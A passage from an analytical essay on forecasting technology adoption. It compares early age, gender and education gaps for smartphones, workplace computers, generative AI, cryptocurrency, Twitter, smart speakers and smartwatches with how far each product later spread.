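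The age gap widened for almost three years before it began to shrink. In log-odds it is now back to its starting size, as it would be if older people were simply adopting later. People over 65 reached 52%, the young adults' 2011 rate, in about 2019, eight years later. They still have not reached the rate young adults had in January 2014, more than twelve years ago. These figures fit a ceiling between 80% and 90% for the over-65s about as well as they fit a delay.

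### What a forecaster would have expected in 2013

Between May 2011 and February 2012, smartphone ownership rose by 11 points among all adults but by only two among over-65s, whose rate Pew Research Center called "largely unchanged". In May 2013, 18% of over-65s owned a smartphone. *Smartphone Ownership 2013* (Smith, 2013) described smartphones as "more of an 'elite' phenomenon" among older adults, common only among those with high incomes. A year later, *Older Adults and Technology Use* (Pew Research Center, 2014) concluded that smartphones had "yet to catch on with all but small pockets" of the older population, and only 5% of people over 80 had one.

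These descriptions were fair, but a forecaster who relied on them would have set a very low ceiling on adoption. The table shows four forecasts for the over-65s that use only data from May 2013 or earlier.

| Method | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over-65s stay at a fifth of young adults' rate, as in 2012 | 19% | 19% |
| Ceiling at twice the 2013 level | 36% at most | 36% at most |
| Straight line in percentage points, 2011 to 2013 | 45% | 63% |
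| Straight line in log-odds, 2011 to 2013 | 67% | 90% |
| Pew's figure | 61% | 79% |

The second method applies the pattern that Sandberg and colleagues observed in early estimates. Smartphone ownership among older people had passed 36% by 2017, when Pew Research Center reported that four in ten had one.

The log-odds line came closest, but small survey errors could have changed its forecast a lot. Pew's 2011 figure for the over-65s came from 637 people, so an error of a point or more was quite likely. If the true shares were 12% in 2011 and 17% in 2013, the same method gives 50% for 2021. If they were 10% and 19%, it gives 81%. A careful forecaster would have had to report that whole range. The crude line in percentage points, which had worked well for the internet, gave a forecast that was far too low.

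The national total was also misleading. Seven Pew surveys between February and December 2012 put smartphone ownership between 43% and 46%, and Rainie noted in September that it had not changed since the start of the year. By May 2013 it was 56%.

Other data gave better clues than the ownership figures to how smartphones would spread. The Benton Institute's *New US Smartphone Growth by Age and Income* reported that more than half of people under 65 who had got a new phone in the three months to January 2012 had chosen a smartphone, well above the share who owned one at the time. Since most people replace their phones every few years, ownership was bound to rise. Nielsen's *Smartphone Milestone* (2014) found that 51% of mobile subscribers over 55 had a smartphone, up ten points in a year. This does not contradict Pew's 18%, because Nielsen's figure excludes people without a mobile phone and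 includes people in their late fifties. It did show that smartphones were spreading fast among people just younger than Pew's oldest group.

The simplest good forecast came from the same 2014 Pew report that mentioned "small pockets", which found that 77% of over-65s had a mobile phone. Assuming that all of them would eventually switch to a smartphone gives a forecast of 77%, two points below the 2026 figure. The forecast is close because two errors nearly cancelled out. Mobile phone ownership among over-65s has since risen to 96%, but 14% still have a phone that is not a smartphone.

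### Older people who switched

Cohort replacement explains much less of this rise than it did for the internet. People who were 50 to 64 in 2011 now make up about three-quarters of the over-65s. If nobody had switched to a smartphone since 2011, about 21% of over-65s would have one today, so cohort replacement accounts for about 10 of the 68 points gained. Most of the rest came from people who switched in their fifties, sixties and seventies.

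Price explains little of the gap in smartphone ownership between old and young, although falling prices are the most obvious reason smartphones spread. Early smartphones were expensive and needed a data plan, but by the middle of the decade American shops sold basic models for under $100. Price certainly mattered among older people, since only 5% of those on low incomes had a smartphone in 2012. But in 2013, only 42% of over-65s with household incomes of $75,000 or more had one, against 76% of all adults at that income. That 34-point gap is nearly as wide as the 37-point gap between all older people and the whole adult population.

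Many over-65s preferred a simpler phone. Smith found in 2011 that 45% of them had a basic mobile phone and 44% had no mobile phone. By 2013, according to Pew, about 59% had a basic phone. Mobile phone ownership had grown by 21 points in two years, and basic phones accounted for two-thirds of that growth, although smartphones were widely available. The share of older mobile phone owners with a basic phone then fell from about three-quarters in 2013 to about one in seven in 2026.

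The clearest case of basic phones being withdrawn came in 2022, when the big American carriers shut down their 3G networks and many old models stopped working. The shutdowns could explain about 12 points of the 68-point rise, less than a fifth, unless many people switched early because they knew the shutdown was coming. Fifty of the 68 points were already in place by February 2021. Of the remaining 18, about six reflect people in their early sixties moving into the age group, and Pew's change of polling method in 2023 may account for some more. The shutdowns did not force anyone to buy a smartphone either, since carriers went on selling basic phones that worked on the newer networks.

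A gradual withdrawal of basic phones is harder to rule out. Makers put their effort into smartphones, and shops gave basic models less and less space. Somebody whose old phone broke in 2017 could still buy another basic one, but might have had to ask for it. Pew's series records only which kind of phone people had, so it cannot separate those who wanted a smartphone from those who took what the shop offered, or from those who switched because a bank, car park or stadium had started to expect customers to use an app.

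The evidence suggests that smartphone ownership passed half of adults before most owners thought the device essential. In Pew's 2014 survey of smartphone owners, 54% described the phone as "not always needed" and 46% as something they "couldn't live without". The question covered owners of all ages, and most of the older people who now have smartphones did not yet own one, so the survey doesn't show why they later bought one. The figures fit best with people switching when an old phone wore out and a smartphone had become the usual replacement, though this is a guess and the details will be wrong for many individuals.

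Switching of this kind makes ownership a poor measure of use. Smith found that 81% of smartphone owners under 30 went online with the phone on a typical day in 2011, compared with 44% of owners over 50. The age gap in how often people went online persisted after ownership spread. In 2021, 48% of adults under 30 told Pew they were online "almost constantly", compared with 8% of those over 65. Generative AI built into existing products raises the same problem, because people can get it without seeking it out.

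### Women in low- and middle-income countries

The American gender gap closed within a few years with little effort from anyone, but the gap in low- and middle-income countries has narrowed far more slowly. *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026), from GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, estimates that women in those countries are 13% less likely than men to own a smartphone and 12% less likely to use the internet on a mobile phone. These percentages are relative to men's rates. TelecomLead's *GSMA Report* puts mobile internet use at 74% among men and 65% among women.

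At a similar stage the American gap was much smaller. When Pew put ownership at 64% of American adults, in December 2014, women were 5% less likely than men to have a smartphone. (Pew's current series gives 59% for that month, which does not affect the comparison between the sexes much.)

The gender gap in mobile internet use fell from 25% in 2017 to 12% in 2025, but recent progress has been uneven. GSMA's *Progress closing the mobile internet gender gap stalls in LMICs* (2025) put the gap at 14% for 2024. The fall since then is small for an estimate based on 16,000 interviews in 14 countries and modelling for other countries. The smartphone gap moved from 14% to 13%, which GSMA describes as relatively unchanged.

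The gender gap in mobile internet use varies widely by region. It is 1% in Latin America and the Caribbean, 4% in East Asia and the Pacific, 25% in South Asia and 26% in Sub-Saharan Africa. Differences in adoption only partly explain this variation. In Latin America, the gap was 6% in 2017, when 57% of women used mobile internet. In the Middle East and North Africa, the gap is 15% today, though a similar share of women (56%) use mobile internet.

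Women in South Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa appear to be about eight years behind men in using mobile internet, whereas American women were less than a year behind men in using smartphones. GSMA's figures imply that about 50% of South Asian men used mobile internet in 2017, and 51% of women do now. In Sub-Saharan Africa, the figures are 36% for men in 2017 and 35% for women now. The relative gap in Sub-Saharan Africa fell from 36% to 26%, but the gap in percentage points fell only from about 13 to 12. The number of women there who do not use mobile internet rose from 211 million to 226 million because the population grew.

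Men and women are almost equally aware of mobile internet, according to GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026), so lack of interest does not explain the delay. The barriers people report most often are the cost of a handset and a lack of literacy and digital skills. Women face both more often because they have less income and education, and social norms add to the difficulty. The gap is also wider in the countryside. In Sub-Saharan Africa, it is 34% in rural areas and 21% in cities, according to ITWeb's (2026) report on the same research. GSMA found that women who get a smartphone use it in ways that "more closely resemble those of men", which suggests that the handset is the main obstacle.

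American experience is a poor guide to these countries because the lagging group there cannot always afford the next phone. Nearly all the older Americans who gave up basic phones could afford to replace them. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 72% of women own a mobile phone and 34% own a smartphone, so more than half of the women with phones have a basic one. If shops there stopped selling basic phones, some of these women would buy a smartphone and others would have no phone.

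Closing the gender gap in mobile internet use would also leave most of the growth still to come. GSMA counts 810 million women and 595 million men in low- and middle-income countries who do not use mobile internet. Raising women's rate of use to men's would add about 200 million users, roughly a seventh of these non-users.

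## Computers at work since 1984

Internet use and smartphone ownership spread to nearly all American adults, and most of the early gaps between groups narrowed. Computers at work spread more slowly and less evenly. In October 1984, 24.6% of employed adults used a computer on the job. By October 2003 the share was 56.1%, growth had slowed to about one percentage point a year, and fewer than a third of service workers used one. Employers usually decided who got a computer, so whether a person used one at work depended more on their job than on their interest in new technology.

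These figures come from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households that the Census Bureau runs mainly to measure employment. In six of the years from 1984 to 2003, the Bureau added questions about computers. According to *Computer Use in the United States* (Kominski, 1988), the 1984 interviewers asked whether people "directly" used a computer at work, to exclude, for example, managers who only read computer listings.

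### Rank and level by occupation

The table compares Kominski's figures for six occupational groups with the 2001 figures in the National Center for Education Statistics' *Percent of workers, 18 years old and over, using computers*. The last two columns are back-tests. They estimate the other groups' 2001 figures using only the 1984 gaps and the 79.7% that managers and professionals reached in 2001. As before, a fixed ratio represents a lower ceiling, and a fixed log-odds gap represents a delay.

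| Occupational group | 1984 | 2001 | Forecast for 2001, ratio fixed | Forecast for 2001, log-odds gap fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and professionals | 39.0% | 79.7% | – | – |
| Technical, sales and administrative support | 38.7% | 68.1% | 79% | 79% |
| Precision production, craft and repair | 10.3% | 30.0% | 21% | 41% |
| Service | 6.1% | 23.8% | 12% | 29% |
| Operators, fabricators and labourers | 5.5% | 19.7% | 11% | 26% |
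| Farming, forestry and fishing | 2.7% | 19.5% | 6% | 15% |

The six groups ranked in the same order in 2001 as in 1984, so the 1984 ranking would have been a perfect forecast of the 2001 ranking. The levels were much harder to predict. Craft, service and factory workers were between the two forecasts, farm workers were above both, and the technical, sales and administrative group was 11 points below both.

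That group had been level with managers in 1984. It later fell behind because sales workers reached only 59% and computer use among clerical workers levelled off early. In 1993, 76.7% of clerical workers used a computer, the highest share of any occupation in the NCES table. Their share was 77.6% in 1997 and 73.8% in 2001, by which time managers, professionals and technicians had all overtaken them. The small fall may be due to a change in the question, which dropped the word "directly" in 2001. Most people in 1984 would have been surprised that clerical use levelled off at about three-quarters, though the clerical group also includes mail carriers and stock clerks.

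By contrast, computer use among factory operators and labourers was low and rose slowly, from 14.9% in 1993 to 17.3% in 1997 and 19.7% in 2001. At that pace they would have needed another fifty years to reach half. Their 2001 share was only about half the level managers had reached in 1984, so even if they were following the same path as managers, they were far more than 17 years behind. For most planning purposes, a delay that long is the same as a lower limit on use.

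The 1984 order is hard to trace to 2003 because the Census Bureau changed its list of occupations in between. The new list moved about three in ten of the old farming group into management, which helps explain why computer use in farming apparently dropped to 11%. Using the new groups, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2003* (2005) that 79.6% of managers and professionals and 67.3% of sales and office workers used a computer at work. The other three groups were all between 26% and 28%. The gap between office work and other work had therefore lasted 19 years, but the order of the groups below it had come to mean very little. Averages for such broad groups also hide large differences. For example, 42% of installation and repair workers used a computer, compared with only 19% of construction workers.

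A forecaster with a second survey would still have overestimated growth. Alan Krueger's *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (1991) found that computer use at work rose between 1984 and 1989 from 7.1% to 11.6% among blue-collar workers and from 33.0% to 48.4% among white-collar workers (a group that appears from the totals to include service workers). Extending both trends to 2001 in log-odds gives 32% and 81%, but the actual shares were about 24% and 64%. Extending them in a straight line in percentage points gives 22% for blue-collar workers, which is close, and 85% for white-collar workers, the least accurate of the four forecasts.

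The log-odds line gives 76% for the whole workforce in 2003, which is 20 points too high. The same method overshot by only five points for the internet in 2015. Growth in computer use at work slowed soon after Krueger's second survey. It averaged 2.4 points a year between 1984 and 1993, according to *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of work by the economists Autor, Katz and Krueger. From 1993 to 2003 it was about one point a year.

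Some of the growth came from a shift toward occupations where computer use was already more common. Managers and professionals made up 24% of workers in 1984 and 31% in 2001. If the mix of occupations had stayed as it was in 1984, total use in 2001 would have been about 51% instead of 54%, so the shift accounts for roughly 3 of the 30 points gained.

The low figures for manual workers partly reflect how the survey defined computer use. The 1989 survey instructions, which Krueger quotes, counted only hands-on use of a computer with a typewriter-like keyboard, so a machinist running a programmed lathe could truthfully have answered no. Many of these workplaces did have computers built into their equipment, which the survey would have missed.

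### The gap by education

Differences in computer use by education followed an even steadier pattern. In 1984, 41.7% of workers with four or more years of college used a computer, compared with 19.6% of those who had stopped after high school. Krueger reports that this 22-point gap grew to 29 points by 1989. NCES figures put the gap between workers with a bachelor's degree and high school graduates at 35 points in 1993. By 2003, according to NCES's *Percentage of workers, 18 years old and over, using computers*, 82.0% of workers with a bachelor's degree and 40.4% of high school graduates used a computer, a gap of 42 points.

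High school graduates used computers at work in 2003 at about the rate college graduates had in 1984. Their use rose by only six percentage points in the ten years to 2003, which suggests they were not catching up. Over the same period, use among people who had not finished high school rose from 10.0% to 15.6%. For at least two decades, workplace computers did not follow the path of the telephone, which less educated people adopted a few years after others. The Census Bureau did not repeat its question about computers at work after 2003, so the supplements cannot show how much of the gap between education groups closed later.

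### Why women led

Women were more likely than men to use a computer at work throughout the period. In 1984, 29.0% of employed women and 21.2% of employed men did so. Among adults with a computer at home, however, 63% of men and 43% of women used it, so greater interest in computers alone does not explain women's lead at work.

Kominski suggested that the jobs women held might explain part of their lead in computer use at work. Technical, sales and administrative support jobs, which included secretaries, employed 45% of working women and 19% of working men. His table of use by sex and occupation shows that 27.4% of women and 20.0% of men used a computer at work, slightly below the headline rates because the base includes people who did not answer. If women had kept their own rate of use in each of the six occupational groups but had been spread across them as men were, 20.7% would have used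 a computer, cutting the gap from 7.4 points to 0.7. Giving men the women's mix of jobs instead leaves a gap of 1.4 points. Occupation therefore accounts for between four-fifths and nine-tenths of women's lead.

The six occupation groups are too broad to show some differences. In technical, sales and administrative jobs, 39% of women and 33% of men used a computer, probably because more of the women were secretaries and more of the men were salesmen. Among managers and professionals, and among service workers, men were slightly more likely to use one.

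As computers spread, women's lead in using them at work grew to 11 points in 1989 and 12 in 1993. It was still 12 points in 2003, when 62.5% of women and 50.5% of men used a computer at work. Forecasters who expected men to catch up in a few years, as women did on the internet, would have been wrong for 19 years. Looking at jobs would have led them to expect the gap to last as long as men and women did different work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gave the same explanation for the 2003 gap, noting that men and women in the same occupation used computers at fairly similar rates. Its earlier report, *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2001* (2002), also attributed women's lead largely to occupation.

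In 2003, 81.5% of women and 82.5% of men with bachelor's degrees used a computer at work, compared with 50.7% of women and 31.9% of men among high school graduates. Women without degrees often worked in offices, while men without degrees more often drove, built or repaired things.

### Generative AI compared with the PC

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) uses the 1984 survey as a baseline for how fast generative AI has spread. Bick, Blandin and Deming copied the wording of the old computer questions to compare the technologies directly. Their main question for workers was "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", and a separate question covered use outside work.

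They put these questions to more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August and November 2024. The respondents came from an online panel run by the survey company Qualtrics, which is not a random sample, so the economists set quotas for the main demographic groups and weighted the answers to match the Current Population Survey on education, employment, occupation and other characteristics. They also ran the questions on a different online panel that December and got almost the same result, 40.7% against 39.6%. Online panels could still attract people who like technology, so the economists compared their results with a Pew poll from February 2024, which recruited by post and included people without internet access. Pew found that 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT, against 29% in the economists' survey. This is reassuring, although Pew's poll took place at least six months earlier,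 when fewer people would have tried ChatGPT.

In the February 2025 revision of the working paper, 39.6% of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI and 26.5% of workers used it for their jobs. Bick and colleagues compared these figures with earlier technologies by years since each one's first mass-market product. At work, generative AI after two years was about level with computers after three, which stood at 25%. Counting all uses, generative AI was well ahead of the internet, which had reached about 20% after two years, and PCs, which had reached about 20% after three.

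The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, in the journal *Management Science*, gives higher figures for late 2024 than the working paper did. It puts use at 45% of adults instead of nearly 40%, and weekly use at work at 27% of workers instead of 23%. It also describes adoption at work as "faster than" that of the PC, where the working paper had said "as fast as". In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, the same economists report that use had reached 54.6% of adults, up ten points in a year. A forecaster who compared that figure with the working paper's 39.6% would get growth of 15 points instead of ten.

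Early users of the two technologies looked alike in some ways. The table gives the working paper's figures for use at work.

| Group of workers | Computers, 1984 | Generative AI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No bachelor's degree | 20.2% | 18.1% |
| Bachelor's degree | 42.5% | 36.2% |
| Graduate degree | 42.3% | 41.1% |
| Aged 18–29 | 24.8% | 28.7% |
| Aged 30–39 | 29.5% | 31.0% |
| Aged 40–49 | 24.6% | 30.5% |
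| Aged 50–64 | 19.4% | 17.5% |
| Men | 21.6% | 29.1% |
| Women | 29.6% | 23.5% |

Gaps in generative AI use at work closely match the 1984 gaps in computer use by education. The age gaps are less alike than the paper's phrase "very similar patterns" suggests, because workers over 50 were only a little behind the youngest group in 1984 and are far behind now. Women led in computer use, whereas men lead in generative AI use, a reversal that Bick and colleagues attribute to the secretaries of 1984. (Their text gives gaps between the sexes of 7.5 points for generative AI and 6 for computers, but the figures in their chart, used here, give 5.6 and 8.) Similar occupations led in both cases, although computer use was more concentrated in a few of them. Office and administrative workers, who led in 1984, use generative AI less than their tasks would suggest. Later surveys, including *What Work Does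 Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), cover what workers use it for in more detail.

The resemblance may help a forecaster predict which groups will use generative AI more than others, since the ranking by education and the divide between office and other work both lasted from 1984 to 2003. It is much less useful for predicting what share of each group will use it. The 1984 profile was compatible with the 40% that high school graduates reached by 2003, but also with anything from half to double that.

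### Launch dates, owned devices and occasional use

Comparisons of how fast the PC, the internet and generative AI spread depend on the start date chosen for each. Bick and colleagues chose August 1981 for the PC, when IBM released its model, April 1995 for the internet, when it opened to commercial traffic, and November 2022 for generative AI, when ChatGPT appeared. They chose the dates partly by asking ChatGPT. They acknowledge that three popular computers, including the Apple II, were on sale from 1977. If 1977 is the start date, computers took seven years to reach a quarter of workers instead of three.

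A bigger problem is that the 1984 question covered any computer, including terminals connected to a mainframe, not just PCs. The Census Bureau itself had been using mainframes since 1951. Krueger cites a survey in which fewer than 10% of workplaces had a PC in 1984. In workplaces of every size, at most 8.5% of white-collar workers had one. Some people shared machines, but most of the 25% must have been using older kinds of computer.

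Both errors make the PC's spread look faster than it was, so generative AI probably did spread faster at work, as the published paper concludes. They also make the PC a less reliable guide to what comes next. The 25% share in 1984 was the result of about three decades of office computing, and the slow growth of the 1990s may have been a late stage of that longer process. Generative AI reached a similar share within two years, so there is little reason to expect its next 19 years to follow the same curve.

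Generative AI spread quickly largely because people already had the equipment. Outside work, about 34% of adults used generative AI in 2024, compared with 5% who used a computer at home in 1984. But only 9% of adults had a computer at home in 1984, and 53% of them used it. In 2022, 97% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access, so about 35% of people with access used generative AI. This comparison favors the PC, since families who bought a computer in the early 1980s presumably wanted one. Still, it suggests that the difference in pace has more to do with the cost of starting than with how much people wanted the product. Bick and colleagues make a similar point about cost. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, adds in *After the ChatGPT Moment* that technologies have generally been spreading faster over time, so it is unsurprising that generative AI outpaced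 the PC.

It is also easy to count as a user of a free product. Of the 26.5% of workers who said they used generative AI for their jobs, about a third had used it every workday in the previous week, and about one in seven had not used it at all that week. On the days they used it, 21% spent less than 15 minutes on it and 32% spent an hour or more. Generative AI assisted an estimated 1% to 5% of all working hours according to the working paper, and 1% to 7% according to the published version. Kominski gives no such figures for computers at work in 1984, but a bank teller or data-entry clerk who reported using one that year probably spent much of the day at the keyboard. If daily use is the fairer comparison, the figure for generative AI was 9% of workers in late 2024, and the matching figure for 1984 is unknown.

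The survey may also have missed some users. It first asked people whether they had heard of generative AI, and the 25.5% who said no skipped the remaining questions. Some of them may well have been using it inside a search engine or a word processor without knowing the name.

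## Technologies that stopped at a minority of users

Bick and colleagues compared generative AI with the PC and the internet, and comparisons with smartphones are equally common. All three are among the most successful consumer technologies. A forecaster who looks only at them has chosen cases by their outcome, and will tend to conclude that early gaps close and growth continues. Political scientists call this pro-innovation bias.

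Karch, Nicholson-Crotty and colleagues (2016) measured the bias from studying only widely adopted innovations, using interstate compacts, which are voluntary agreements between American states. They analysed all 43 national compacts, including 20 that ten or fewer states had joined, and then only the 19 with at least 20 members, the kind of sample researchers usually choose. The influence of neighbouring states looked more than twice as strong in the smaller sample, while the number of previous members mattered almost twice as much in the full set. A forecaster therefore can't correct for the bias by adjusting every estimate in the same direction. The same statistical problem applies to forecasts of technology use, although states joining compacts are only a distant parallel to people buying gadgets.

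Smart speakers, such as the Amazon Echo, show how the bias can inflate a forecast. According to Edison Research's *The Infinite Dial 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of Americans aged 12 and over, 7% owned one in 2017 and 27% in 2020. A straight line in log-odds through those two figures gives 90% in 2026, about the current level of smartphone ownership. Actual smart speaker ownership in 2026 is 39%.

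### Cryptocurrency

In 2015, 1% of American adults had ever used Bitcoin. By September 2021, 16% had invested in, traded or used some cryptocurrency, according to Pew Research Center's *16% of Americans say they have ever invested in, traded or used*. The two questions differed, but a log-odds line drawn through the answers would have reached about 60% by January 2026. The actual figure was 19%, according to Pew Research Center's *About 1 in 5 Americans have used crypto* (2026).

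In 2021, 22% of men and 10% of women had used cryptocurrency, and by 2026 the shares were 27% and 11%. The gender gap widened from 12 percentage points to 16, from a ratio of 2.2 to 2.5, and from 0.9 to 1.1 in log-odds. A forecaster who knew men's 2026 rate and held either the ratio or the log-odds gap at its 2021 value would have predicted 12% or 13% for women, close to the actual 11%. But the 2021 gap would not have helped predict the overall level of use in 2026.

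The age gap shrank over the same period, apparently more because young users grew older than because older people joined. Use among under-30s fell from 31% to 26%. If under-30s are a fifth of adults, use among everyone else rose from about 12% to about 17%. These figures count anyone who has ever used cryptocurrency, so unless the fall is survey error, it comes from people moving between age groups. Many of the young users of 2021 are now in their thirties, and people who have turned 18 since then have taken it up less. The American Institute for Boys and Men's *Young men and cryptocurrency* also concludes that much of the user base joined in the boom of 2020 and 2021 and stayed. Some older people joined too, since use rose among men over 50.

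Ever-use figures also hide a dip in cryptocurrency use. The Federal Reserve's *Banking* (2026) measures use in the past year, which fell from 12% of adults in 2021 to 7% in 2023, then rose to 10% in 2025. Only 2% of adults used cryptocurrency to pay for something or send money in 2025, and nearly all other users held it as an investment.

### Twitter

Twitter launched in July 2006. In November 2010, 8% of internet users, or 6% of all adults, used it, according to *8% of online Americans use Twitter* (Smith and Rainie, 2010). Among internet users, 10% of women and 7% of men used it, as did 14% of those under 30 and 4% of those over 65. Older people were also less likely to be online, so among all adults in those age groups, the shares were roughly 13% and 2%.

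An earlier version of the question would have misled a forecaster. From 2008, Pew asked whether people used "Twitter or another service" to share or see updates, and the share of internet users saying yes rose from 6% in August 2008 to 24% in September 2010. A log-odds line through those two figures reaches 90% in early 2015. Smith and Rainie noted that some analysts and readers mistook the 24% for Twitter's own audience, which was a third of that size.

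Social media as a whole did go on to spread, from 44% of Americans aged 12 and over in 2010 to 85% in 2026, according to Edison Research. Twitter, now called X, is at 30%, compared with 68% for Facebook and 54% for Instagram. Two readings so far apart don't show when Twitter's growth slowed, but after nearly twenty years it still reaches fewer than a third of people. Likewise, a forecast for ChatGPT is not a forecast for generative AI as a whole.

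Women's early lead did not last either. Edison Research describes X as skewing male, and men make up 74% of the people who use it more than any other social network. That figure is not directly comparable with the one from 2010, when women made up nearly 60% of all users, not just the most committed ones. Still, the 2010 gap did not suggest that X's most committed users would be mostly men.

People used Twitter infrequently from the beginning. In 2010 only 2% of internet users were on Twitter on a typical day. Of the 102 users Smith and Rainie questioned in more detail, 41% checked other people's posts less often than every few weeks, or never.

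### Smart speakers

After the fast start, smart speaker ownership stayed between 33% and 36% from 2021 to 2025. Pew Research Center's figures are similar. *5 things to know about Americans and their smart speakers* reports that 25% of adults owned one in June 2019, and *People in their 30s and 40s* (2026) reports 35% in February 2026. RAIN News' *Pew*, a summary of the 2019 survey, gives that year's figures by age.

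| Age | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 32% | 33% |
| 30–49 | 28% | 41% |
| 50–64 | 19% | 36% |
| 65 and over | 19% | 24% |

The gap between the youngest and oldest adults narrowed from 13 points to 9, and from 0.7 to 0.4 in log-odds. The youngest group gained only one point in nearly seven years, so the older groups were catching up with a group whose use had almost stopped growing. A forecaster might have mistaken the narrowing gap for a sign that older adults were adopting later.

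One smart speaker serves a whole household, which probably explains why people in their thirties and forties now lead, since they are more likely than under-30s to run their own home. A gender gap is also hard to see when couples share a speaker, and Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports little or no difference between men and women.

In *Technology Usage poll results*, a poll of American adult citizens, 28% were using a smart speaker and 18% had stopped using one, so about four in ten of those who had ever used one had quit. For smartphones, the figures were 94% and 3%. People may also stop using a technology because they have replaced it. Half of the people in the poll had stopped using a desktop computer, and most of them presumably moved to a laptop or a phone.

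TechInsights' *Global Smart Speaker Market Decline Continues* (2026) forecasts that worldwide shipments of speakers and smart displays will fall 6% this year because of weak demand, a lack of new hardware and competition from voice assistants on phones. But Edison's 39% for 2026 is the highest figure in its series. The research firm Parks Associates, quoted in Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), reports that half of American households have a speaker or smart display, counting only those with internet access.

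So the plateau may not be permanent. Edison found that 12% of Americans listened to a podcast each month in both 2010 and 2013, so a forecaster in 2013 could reasonably have listed podcasts among stalled products. By 2024 the share was 47%. It is now 58%, although Edison has counted watching as well as listening since 2025. The gap between men and women grew from three points to eight in the last two years of that rise.

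### Smartwatches

Smartwatches had the most lopsided start. In December 2014, 2% of American adults owned one, and 71% of the owners were men, according to NPD Group's *The Demographic Divide* (2015). Assuming equal numbers of men and women, about 2.8% of men and 1.2% of women owned one, a log-odds gap of 0.9. This estimate is based on only about 100 owners in a survey of 5,000.

By February 2026, 40% of women and 34% of men had a smartwatch. Applied to the men's 34%, the 2014 ratio of women's to men's rates would have predicted 14% for women, and the 2014 log-odds gap would have predicted 17%. Both forecasts are less than half the actual figure and wrongly put men ahead.

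The most likely reason is that smartwatches took over much of what fitness trackers did. In the same survey, NPD found that one in ten adults owned a fitness tracker and that 54% of those owners were women. It expected the two devices to stay separate, because a tracker did one job and a smartwatch was "trying to be a little bit of everything for everyone". By 2019, Pew was asking about both together. Pew Research Center's *About one-in-five Americans use a smart watch or fitness tracker* (2020) reported that 25% of women and 18% of men regularly wore one.

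Of the four products, smartwatches show the strongest evidence of continued growth. Pressman (2017), in *Apple and Fitbit Dominated Holiday Sales of Wearables*, reported that 15.6% of American consumers owned a smartwatch or fitness band at the end of 2016 and wrote that the "wearable revolution" had yet to arrive. Pew's 2019 figure for regular wearers was 21%, and Pew Research Center's *Just under half of adults under 50 have a smartwatch* (2026) gives 37% for smartwatches alone. The wording changed each time, from owning to wearing to having, so these figures give only an approximate rate of growth.

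Use among young adults is also still growing. Demo Memo's *Who Wears a Fitness Tracker?* (2019), which summarises a Gallup poll, puts the use of trackers, including the Apple Watch, at 28% among people aged 18 to 34. In 2026, 44% of both under-30s and people aged 30 to 49 have a smartwatch, compared with 35% of those aged 50 to 64 and 24% of over-65s.

### What the early gaps had in common

The table compares these products with the internet and smartphones. The gaps are in log-odds because the products had such different levels of adoption when they were surveyed. A positive number means that men, or under-30s, had higher adoption. Cells are blank where surveys did not report a gap or used age groups that don't match. X's latest share covers people aged 12 and over.

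| Technology | Early share | Early gap, men over women | Early gap, under-30s over over-65s | Latest share | Latest gap, men over women | Latest gap, under-30s over over-65s | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 52% (2000) | 0.2 | 2.7 | 96% (2026) | 0.1 (2015) | 2.5 | 26 |
| Smartphones | 35% (2011) | 0.4 | 2.2 | 91% (2026) | 0.1 | 2.2 | 15 |
| Cryptocurrency | 16% (2021) | 0.9 | – | 19% (2026) | 1.1 | – | 4 |
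| Twitter/X | 6% (2010) | −0.4 | 2.1 | 30% (2026) | men lead | – | 15 |
| Smart speakers | 25% (2019) | – | 0.7 | 35% (2026) | about 0 | 0.4 | 7 |
| Smartwatches | 2% (2014) | 0.9 | – | 37% (2026) | −0.3 | 0.9 | 11 |

The size of the gender gap does not distinguish products that spread from those that stopped. The internet's entry is small only because half of adults were online by 2000. In 1995 men's lead online was about 0.9, almost the same as for cryptocurrency in 2021 and smartwatches in 2014. The internet gap had nearly closed by 2000, while the cryptocurrency gap grew and the smartwatch gap reversed.

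The direction of a gap and the speed at which it narrows don't help much with forecasting either. Women led on Twitter and men led on smartphones. The gender gap for smartphones narrowed, but their age gap is the same size in log-odds as it was in 2011. The age gap for smart speakers has narrowed, though they are only at 35% adoption. Cryptocurrency is the only product here whose gender gap is known to have widened as growth stalled, and the gender gap for podcasts widened during a boom.

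A wide age gap early on, if anything, suggests that a technology will spread further. When 35% of adults had a smartphone, 52% of under-30s and 11% of over-65s had one. Smart speakers are at 35% now, with shares of 33% and 24% in the same age groups. Smartphones went on to reach 91% of adults. At the same overall level of adoption, a wider gap means that more of the leading group already uses the product, which shows how widely people adopt it when they face few obstacles. High early use in one group does not guarantee further growth, however. In 2021, 43% of men under 30 had used cryptocurrency, and the share in that age group has since fallen to 38%.

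Whether use was still rising in the leading group separates the technologies that spread widely from those that stopped at a minority of users. Smartphone ownership among under-30s went from 52% to 83% in less than three years, and internet use in that age group went from 70% to 83% in five. Among under-30s, smart speakers gained one point in nearly seven years, and cryptocurrency lost five points in four years. By this test, smartwatches are still spreading. But the test depends on the growth rate in the leading group, which the gap alone doesn't show. It is also nearly circular, since it identifies products that stopped growing by their lack of growth, and it would have given the wrong answer for podcasts during their plateau.

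In *Harbingers of Failure*, Anderson, Lin and colleagues (2015) give some reason to think that who the early users are can matter. They followed 8,809 new products in a convenience store chain, 40% of which survived three years, and found that some customers reliably bought products that failed. The more of these customers bought a product early on, the less likely it was to last. However, the researchers identified them by their past purchases, and sex and age are much cruder labels. Buying a four-dollar snack is also very different from buying a phone.

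### What else differed

Limited usefulness is at least as plausible an explanation as the gaps. Smartphones and the internet were useful to people with no interest in technology. Cryptocurrency has offered most Americans little beyond a speculative investment, and a smart speaker mostly does things a phone can already do.

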